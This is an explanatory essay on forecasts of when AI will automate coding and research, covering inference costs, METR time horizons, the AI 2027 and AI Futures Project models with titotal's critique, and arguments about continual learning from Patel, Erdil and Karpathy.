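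Progress in capabilities has not visibly slowed. According to Epoch AI, the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If reasoning training had produced only a single jump, the rise should have slowed by now.

This doesn't refute the argument about compute, because other kinds of progress may have taken over. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that reasoning models might keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had caused most of their progress. Wiblin attributes Anthropic's model Mythos, which put frontier capabilities about three months ahead of trend, to a new pretraining run. Two years of steady progress look more like faster growth than a one-off gain, though a gain spread over several years could still run out.

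### A bill that comes with every answer

Longer thinking raises a different doubt about the trend, because its cost recurs with every answer. If a developer spends $100 million on extra training and then serves ten billion answers, the training adds one cent to the cost of each. If the developer instead gets the same improvement by letting the model think 30 times longer, it pays for 30 times as many tokens on every answer.

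Ord argued that this had driven much of the recent progress and couldn't go on for long. He applied the argument to METR's time horizons by dividing a model's cost on a task by the time a human expert needs for it. In data METR published with its results for GPT-5, the model cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks. On two-hour tasks it cost about $120 an hour, as much as a human software engineer. The cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, although the tasks were less than three times as long. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may have been too high.

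If the longest tasks on METR's chart are possible only at such prices, the trend overstates what companies can afford to use. Wiblin largely accepted this conclusion in January 2026. Developers had been able to raise thinking time quickly because they started from almost zero. They could afford to go from no thinking to one minute, but there weren't enough chips in the world to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. He took this as a reason to expect slower progress in 2026 and 2027.

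### Longer chains for longer tasks

A month later, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* pointed out that a model may write more tokens either because it is thinking harder about the same kind of task or because it is doing a bigger task. A person also needs eight times as long to do eight times as much work, and that doesn't mean they have become less efficient.

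The table shows the difference with invented numbers, for a human who earns $100 an hour.

| Case (illustrative) | Human time for the task | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $100 | $3 | 3% |
| Same model, thinking ten times longer | 1 hour | $100 | $30 | 30% |
| Newer model, bigger task at the same efficiency | 8 hours | $800 | $24 | 3% |
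| Newer model, bigger task at ten times the hourly cost | 8 hours | $800 | $240 | 30% |

The newer model in the third row writes about eight times as many tokens as the older one, but it is no closer to the point where a human would be cheaper. Cost alone would not stop developers from repeating that kind of progress indefinitely. In the second and fourth rows, the advantage over human labour disappears after about another threefold increase. Cost becomes a limit when it grows faster than the length of the tasks a model can do.

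Redwood Research expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to the work up to a certain length of task, as it does for people, and extra thinking to help less and less beyond that. A better model extends the proportional range, so tasks that were expensive for its predecessor become routine. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, although its charts used made-up data. It named the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception, since some of the key advances there were probably ways to use much more inference compute relative to human cost.

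Wiblin reports that Redwood Research later analysed METR's tasks and found that the cost of a model successfully completing a task had stayed near 3% of the human cost as the tasks grew longer. Chains of thought had become hundreds or thousands of times longer over several years, mainly because models were doing much more substantial work. Token prices had also fallen somewhat.

Both sides can therefore cite the same growth in tokens. Ord compared two models on the same mathematics benchmark problems. The time a person needs for each problem hadn't changed, so a reasoning chain 30 times longer meant 30 times more thinking per unit of human work. The step from ordinary to reasoning models did depend heavily on spending more per task. Redwood Research's result covers the following years, when models moved on to longer tasks and the cost per unit of human work didn't keep rising.

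On METR's tasks, however, the two sides disagree. Ord found a weak upward trend in hourly cost among a handful of models. Part of the difference may come from measuring at different points on a model's cost curve. At their most efficient points, the models in Ord's data cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, against $120 for the engineer. Three per cent of the engineer's cost is $3.60, well within that range. The alarming figures came from the far end of the curves, where each model was close to its limit and more thinking hardly helped.

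The cost of a given level of capability also falls quickly once a model has reached it. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell roughly threefold over those eight months, or about 5x a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5x to 10x a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

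The trend may be slower outside benchmarks, because the small, cheap models that match older frontier models on tests tend to be more brittle in use. But if it roughly holds, high inference costs mostly delay the wide use of an ability rather than prevent it. A task that at first costs ten times too much to automate would become affordable in twelve to seventeen months.

In July 2026, Wiblin partly withdrew his earlier suggestion that longer thinking might have caused more than half of the gains in 2025, and that AI labour was on its way to costing more than human labour. He came to think that inference costs won't seriously limit capabilities in the next few years, because of Redwood Research's result and companies' willingness to pay large sums for useful AI work. He remained cautious about Redwood's result because it was one analysis of one benchmark. The change was one of five developments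 in 2026 that together, after he weighed them against evidence for a later date, shortened his timeline to AGI by about a year.

### Room for thirty times more thinking

If AI costs 3% as much as a human, a user could let it think about 30 times longer before the two cost the same. Wiblin describes this as a one-off opportunity to improve performance on especially important tasks. Afterwards, progress would return to its previous rate, and the AI would no longer be cheaper than a human.

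The improvement might be modest. Redwood Research suggests, as an example, that eight times more inference compute might double a model's time horizon on tasks that are easy to check. At that rate, 30 times more compute would give about 1.6 doublings, roughly tripling the horizon. With horizons doubling every four months, users would get that performance six or seven months early.

A second method gives a somewhat larger estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that saving 1 OOM of training compute takes roughly 1.4 OOMs more inference compute. A 30x increase in inference compute is about 1.5 OOMs, so the extra thinking would replace about 1 OOM of training compute, or about a year's growth in effective compute. The paper also finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, so some models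 couldn't use the whole 30x.

There also isn't enough AI compute to give every current task 30 times more thinking. The world's supply is tripling every year, but without gains in efficiency, it would take about three years of that growth to reach that level. Developers would have to reserve the extra thinking for work that is worth the price. Wiblin thinks AI companies might pay it to replace their own very expensive research staff.

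## AI 2027 and its successor model: giving each missing ability its own delay

A company that could replace its research staff with AI would develop its next models faster, so some forecasters treat the automation of AI engineering as the key milestone. One such forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) asked when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system has to carry out experiments, but people can still decide which ones are worth doing.

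Lifland and Jurkovic used two forecasting methods. In the first, they extended METR's trend in time horizons. In the second, "benchmarks and gaps", they started from a test they expected models to master soon, listed the abilities that a model that mastered it would still lack, and gave each one its own delay. Lifland put much more weight on the second method because it models the missing abilities explicitly.

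### From a mastered benchmark to a superhuman coder

The test is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks such as writing a training script or making code run faster. Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would reach in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2, and the curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

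A model at that level could still be a poor engineer, because RE-Bench tasks take a person about a day, need little knowledge of existing code and come with a program that scores every attempt. The table lists the remaining gaps, with median estimates of their size in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column comes from two forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
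|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
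| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Only the time-horizon and cost gaps are based on much data. For the time-horizon gap, Lifland guessed that a model that saturates RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of nearly 3 hours, and that the milestone requires about 90 hours. That increase takes five doublings, or 15 months at his central estimate of three months per doubling for that stage. The simulation, which allowed the pace to change, gave 18 months.

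The estimate for feedback loops shows how much the other estimates depend on judgement. Lifland guessed that removing the repeated scored attempts would set a model back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this covered only 5% to 50% of the difference between RE-Bench and work that is very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He then kept only 10% to 50% of the result, because he thought a model that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have learned most of what it needed. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine these ranges, which produced an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months, with a midpoint of 6.

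Jurkovic measured how long models took to match their performance on METR's tidy tasks on its messier ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. He expected earlier progress to close part of the gap, and estimated a delay of 3 months. FutureSearch estimated 18 months because it doubted that models would plan well without easily obtained feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

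FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* broadly accepts the date for RE-Bench, so the disagreement is almost entirely about the gaps. The gaps are the part of the forecast where unhobbling matters, and they have the least data.

The list may also be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people have a poor sense of which abilities a job requires, and tend to discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they knew about. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, with the concession that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. Lifland allows 5.5 months for unknown gaps, about an eighth of his total. If they turned out to be as large as the known ones, he would have to allow 37 months.

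### One path through the gaps

If a model saturates RE-Bench in the middle of 2026, the year the fitted curve gives, Lifland's 42.5 months of gaps would end in early 2030 at the 2024 pace.

The model assumes that better AI speeds up research along the way. Half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from compute, on the authors' estimate, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. When a model saturates RE-Bench, algorithmic progress is about 17% faster than in 2024, so overall progress is about 9% faster. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, Lifland expects algorithmic progress to be 8.5 times as fast, which makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast. In between, the pace rises exponentially with the share of the gaps crossed. If G is the size of the gaps, a the starting pace and b the final pace, the calendar time is

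G × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

With G = 42.5, a = 1.09 and b = 4.75, the result is about 20 months. The superhuman coder then arrives around March 2028, or a month earlier inside the company, because developers have their best models before release.

Lifland's published median from this method was December 2028, later than this path. The median of the sum is larger than the sum of the medians because his 80% interval for saturating RE-Bench ran as late as January 2031, and each gap has a small chance of taking many years. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

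By the same arithmetic, if an unhobbling technique let models work without external feedback and removed the whole 6-month gap, the superhuman coder would arrive about three months earlier. With FutureSearch's estimate for that gap and the same speed-up from AI research, it would arrive almost nine months earlier.

Each gap adds to the total delay in this model. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as the previous one plus a further difficulty, so AI has to cross the gaps one after another. They allowed for some overlap by making later gaps smaller. For example, they gave parallel projects little more than a month because a model that can handle a huge codebase probably has most of the skills already.

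### The story's dated breakthroughs

The AI 2027 story describes the same stretch of progress very differently. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs. One lets its models reason and remember without writing everything out as text. The other is a better way to train a model on the results of its own slowest and most compute-heavy work. The next model uses both and is a superhuman coder.

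The forecast includes neither breakthrough. It estimates how long it will be before AI can handle a month-long project, without specifying whether better memory, larger training runs or something else will make this possible. Doubt that artificial memory will arrive in 2027 is therefore a good objection to the story but not necessarily to the forecast, and the forecast doesn't show that the breakthroughs are likely.

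The year 2027 was not the authors' median either. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely single year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

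### Extending the time horizon

The other method in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast extrapolates time horizons instead of listing gaps. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and estimates when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder.

Lifland also accounted for the missing abilities when choosing what time horizon would be long enough. He thought an AI that could reliably do six-month tasks from real work would probably suffice. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people whose times it used as the human baseline were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. He therefore required a 10-year horizon on tasks like METR's, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic required only six weeks.

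Both gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling takes less time than the one before, because long tasks may depend on a limited set of skills. An AI that has learned to plan, keep track of its work and correct its mistakes over a month may need little more to manage two months, whereas going from one day to two may still require new skills. They also pointed to the faster growth in METR's data since 2024, though they noted that there were few data points. If doublings shorten, each takes 10% less time than the last.

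Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and the first takes 4 months. At a steady pace the ten take 40 months. If each is 10% shorter than the last, they take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 26 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 10% chance that each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, in which case the ten doublings would take 64 months.

A missing ability adds less delay if doubling times shorten. Lifland's step from six months to ten years requires 4.3 extra doublings. These would delay the superhuman coder by about 19 months if each doubling took 4.5 months, but by less than five months if doubling times shorten, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes only about a month. A forecaster who expects strong shortening therefore has little reason to worry about the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Because this favors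 a short timeline, the shortening itself needs good evidence.

### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal looked for that evidence and found very little. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, first turned the verbal rule into an equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and α the reduction per doubling, the horizon after time t is

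H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T/α. In the example above, T/α is 4/0.1, or 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that ten would take at a steady pace. With the forecast's own numbers, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, at the end of 2028. T/α doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one, so the curve gives a date before 2029 even for an AI that can do only a nanosecond of work and has to reach a trillion years. A Reddit user tried something similar in the full simulation, using a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

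titotal accepts that a curve can be a useful approximation for a while even if it eventually breaks down. But then its authors need a reason to choose it over the many other curves that grow faster than an exponential. The original model gave no explanation for the 10% and included no uncertainty about it, although the result depends on it heavily.

Titotal also doubted the argument from skills. An amateur with some tutorials can often finish a week's job, whereas a year's job may require years of experience. Language models also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. The recent acceleration might only be a one-time boost from training models as agents, a possibility METR itself had raised. In that case, the forecast would be treating a one-off gain from unhobbling as permanently accelerating growth.

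Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They dropped one of their arguments for shortening, conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. But they defended the general idea of shortening, especially for long tasks, since going from 100 years of work to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. They also argued that forecasters can't leave out an important factor just because nobody has measured it, and that their model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even without built-in shortening.

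*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a forecast's curves have to match past data, and considers titotal too strict in places. Nobody could have measured in 2025 whether being able to do month-long tasks makes two-month tasks easy, because no model could do either. That is a reason to include the possibility in a forecast, but it doesn't justify a particular rate. The simulation's precise-looking output made it easy to miss that the rate was a guess.

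By the time titotal published, Lifland had revised the model in response to other feedback. In the May 2025 version, doubling times become more likely to shorten as horizons grow, and the rate of shortening is uncertain. His median moved from December 2028 to March 2030 using benchmarks and gaps, and from August 2027 to February 2029 using time horizons. The biggest cause of both shifts was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more research effort. None of the listed changes was a new finding about what AI could do.

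### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single simulation. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, which must also be far faster and cheaper.

The new model no longer uses the list of gaps. It estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs by extending METR's trend to a required time horizon. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow as chips, staff and AI assistance change. It also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, though this matters mostly after AI has automated coding.

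With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder's projected arrival moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new model. The AI Futures Project divided this five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | 1 year |
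| Research needs compute for experiments as well as people | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay, about an eighth of the total, came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Fixing a bug accounted for part of the two years in the first row. The version of the old model with steady doublings had forecast September 2028, and the delay relative to that date was a little over three years.

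The forecasters had never relied completely on the old model, so their personal forecasts moved less. Lifland had already put his overall median for the superhuman coder at 2030 because he suspected mistakes in the model. He similarly moved the new model's date for the automated coder from late 2030 to 2032, partly because he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

During those eight months, the forecasters had mainly changed their minds about how much a half-automated research department can achieve. In the model, no limit on AI had become harder to remove. Someone who heard only that AI 2027's dates had moved back by several years might easily have concluded that AI had fallen short of the forecasters' expectations.

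The dispute over whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last also continued. AI Futures Project prefers a curve in which the horizon eventually becomes infinite, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. With Kokotajlo's settings, this curve gave an automated coder in 2029. A constant doubling time gave 2034, or 2030 at the faster recent pace of about four months per doubling. The choice of curve could therefore move the date by as much as the whole revision had, or by only about a year, depending on the assumed pace.

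Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about what current AI can't do, because so many of them had proved false over the last decade. The exceptions were continual learning and learning from less data, which he thought might be real limits. The model has no date for either ability, and he doubted that AI needs either one to automate AI research.

### Faster progress in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the direction of the previous revision, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main cause this time was new evidence. METR had published an improved version of its measurements and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and time horizons were still growing at the fast pace that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling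 time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If a milestone is ten doublings away and the doubling time stays constant, Kokotajlo's change alone reduces the wait from 55 months to 40.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this moves the forecast about six months earlier, or somewhat less if doublings shorten. Of all the changes, this one comes closest to accounting for a removed bottleneck. The required horizon includes an allowance for everything METR's tasks leave out, so lowering it means that less seems to be missing. But he based the change on a general impression of one model, and the update doesn't name any limit that Opus 4.6 had overcome.

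The faster doubling time can't be attributed to unhobbling either, because METR's trend combines unhobbling with every other source of progress. If a developer had solved long-term memory that winter, the forecast would have reflected it only through longer time horizons for that developer's models.

Claude Code's revenue supported the same conclusion, having reached an annualised rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after release. The forecasters also compared events with the AI 2027 story and judged that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the story, which would put the automated coder in 2028.

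### Coding speed and revenue as new anchors

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was openly dissatisfied with time horizons. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people's different opinions about how doubling times would shorten led to vastly different dates. The group therefore added coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers) and revenue as ways to estimate how capable an automated coder has to be.

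A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that grows is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

so the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028. The full model also lets the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

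The current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic employees surveyed in April estimated it at 4x on average. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04x and Kokotajlo's other numbers stayed the same, the automated coder would arrive about two years later, in 2030.

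The growth rate is based mainly on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after correcting for Mythos Preview, a model that was ahead of the company's usual trend. The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is the median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower.

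The AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guess how much annual revenue an AI company will have when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company reserves for its customers, as well as on AI capability.

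All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence because the anchors differ only in how they set the capability an automated coder needs. They share the rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows, and the same people chose the numbers for all three. Those people tried not to look at the results while choosing, except Lifland, who had seen the simplified uplift model's results, and they admit that they may have been biased without noticing.

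The medians became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo set his forecast one month earlier than the model's because progress now seemed to be running at about 75% of the story's speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. The forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. So this revision, like the one in December, was mostly about method.

Uplift comes closer than time horizons to measuring the effect of unhobbling on real work. If giving a model a new tool or better memory makes engineers faster, uplift rises even if benchmark scores don't. But high uplift doesn't require full automation. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, the team would be 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but it would still need people for that 5%.

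A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on AI Futures Project's website, asking how a speed-up could ever show that a company can do without its programmers. The reply was that AI is taking over the work in a continuous transition, and uplift measures how far that transition has gone. The full model also assumes this. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve that always passes 100% eventually, because the forecasters consider it unrealistic that people will stay better at some coding tasks forever. One setting allows for a long tail of difficult tasks, but none allows for an ability that stays missing while everything else improves.

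Brendan Halstead, who added his own forecast in August, thinks the bottleneck for an automated coder may be AI's reasoning about what is true and its alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what people want. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, and skill can't make up for them, uplift would grow more slowly. Partly to allow for unknown problems of this kind, he put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

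## Continual learning: forecasts that wait for a missing ability

The AI Futures Project's model assumes that AI will eventually manage every coding task if progress continues. Other forecasters think that current models lack at least one necessary ability, and that the milestone can't arrive until researchers add it. Many of them name continual learning, the ability to improve lastingly from experience on the job. Unlike the removable limits that Aschenbrenner used to argue for an early date, a limit that nobody knows how to remove supports a later one.

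The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why chatbots lack this ability. Developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. After the freeze, the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. It may read notes about them, but its weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

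### Patel's argument from learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce it. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him. These are short, self-contained language tasks that should suit a language model, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. A new human editor might also have started at 5 but would then have improved, whereas the models did not improve as he used them. He still hires people for the work.

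Patel concludes that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A user can't teach a model this way and can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

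Patel considers three possible substitutes for continual learning. The first is the context window. He agrees that models improve within a session. After he has rewritten a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one are often good, but it loses what it learned about his style when the session ends. The second is to carry a summary forward, as Claude Code does. He found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. The third is reinforcement learning on each task. His editors never needed anyone to build a training environment for every part of their job, and he doubts that models will soon be able to build good ones for themselves.

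In June 2025 he said he would take an even bet on each of two forecasts. The first was that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. The second was that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

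Patel thinks a model that learns on the job might soon become superintelligent in practice, even without further advances in algorithms, because its copies could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. But he expects the growth of training compute to slow after 2030, and the chance of AGI in any given year to fall with it. If a missing ability delays AGI past 2030, the delay could therefore be much longer than the time researchers need to supply that ability.

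Kokotajlo, one of two other forecasters who replied to the essay, agreed with most of it but gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate coding first and then speed up research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within months. In his view, the timing of the missing ability depends on the abilities that come before it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a median close to Patel's but disagreed about the reason. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. On this view, AI is worse at this than people because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each experience, but both abilities are measurable and were already improving.

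Greenblatt also argued that AI may not need to learn as efficiently as people do. A human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. With that much compute, an AI that learned as much per operation as the best people do would be vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it learned that efficiently, by using far more data and compute than any person could. He added that a little fine-tuning would probably make AI good enough at Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody was selling it in an easy-to-use form.

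### Erdil and the abilities still to come

Patel's forecast depends mainly on when AI gains one ability. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom he interviewed in April 2025, think AI still needs several. They had worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil expected AI to become able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner.

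Erdil asked how many core abilities AI had gained in the past 10 or 15 years and how many it still needed. Besiroglu's rough estimate was one major ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of training compute. Over nine or ten orders of magnitude, AI had mastered complex games, then language, and then abstract reasoning with coding and some mathematics. It might still lack coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and full understanding of images and video. Yet Besiroglu thought compute could grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before it took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

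Suppose three abilities remain and each needs another 3 OOMs of compute. If compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year, the first 3.5 OOMs take until about the end of 2030. If growth then falls to 0.3 OOM a year, a rate invented for this illustration, the other 5.5 OOMs take 18 more years and the last ability arrives around 2049. If only two abilities remain, the last arrives around 2039. Counting one more ability thus moves the forecast about ten years later, although it's debatable whether long-term coherence and independent action are separate abilities.

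Patel argued to them for unhobbling: turning a base model into a chatbot had taken perhaps 1% more compute, and adding reasoning had taken similarly little, so the ability to act independently might not take much either. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. To get reasoning in 2015, researchers would first have had to train a model on trillions of words, using tens of thousands of chips, and then make it fast enough to practise. Enthusiasts could also have wrongly called AlphaZero a small AGI that only needed text and context.

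Patel also brought up a version of Claude that played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Erdil replied that it could probably tell a player stuck in the cave of Mount Moon what to do next, yet it got stuck there itself for 48 hours. Patel suggested that the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy. Calling something a hobble is difficult in practice because a model can have the relevant knowledge and still be far from using it, and nobody can tell from the outside how much work connecting the two will take.

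The compute figures are therefore weak support for a date. They measure the compute needed to build all of an ability's prerequisites, so they are of little use in forecasting the next ability if its prerequisites already exist.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, bases his forecast on revenue rather than the count. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Because fast-growing industries usually slow down, his median forecast for full automation is about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within 10. He also expects AI to need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces, and calculates that the world might have enough in about 20 years.

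Later evidence counts against one of his supporting claims. Revenue per AI chip had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI had automated much of the economy. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown over six months at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year, while the world's AI compute was only tripling. Six months of growth at two companies can't rule out a slowdown. Erdil points out that internet companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s but have doubled it at most twice since, after inflation.

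### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made a similar forecast about agents. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel asked him why he spoke of a "decade of agents" when others were talking about a year. Karpathy replied that people couldn't yet employ an agent as they would an intern, because agents lacked intelligence, struggled with images and with using a computer, and didn't remember what they were told. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years.

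Karpathy described the number as intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail. Some of that experience supports Besiroglu's view. At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It clicked almost at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Researchers had to build large language models before such agents became workable.

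His view was part of a wider shift towards later dates. During 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons for that year's pessimism, including the lack of visible progress on continual learning.

### Context, notes and new weights

Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and its context window to working memory. A model gives roughly correct answers about a book from its training data, but much better ones when the relevant chapter is in its context.

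Patel offered a calculation that may explain part of the difference. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model processes a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, around 35 million times as much.

**Longer context** keeps all this detail but needs a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a single conversation of a million tokens fills 320 gigabytes. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a million tokens is about four weeks of human thought, so the six months of experience Patel wanted in a video editor would be roughly 6 million tokens and 2 terabytes. More memory-efficient designs reduce these figures. A model must also find the important details in what it has kept, and current models get worse at this as the text grows.

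**Written notes and retrieval** take fewer resources. The model saves lessons in files, and the scaffold finds the relevant ones and puts them in the context of a later session. Compaction works in much the same way. Developers already have reason to train models to do this well, because long tasks depend on it. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Notes work well for facts, instructions and decisions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, as in the saxophone example.

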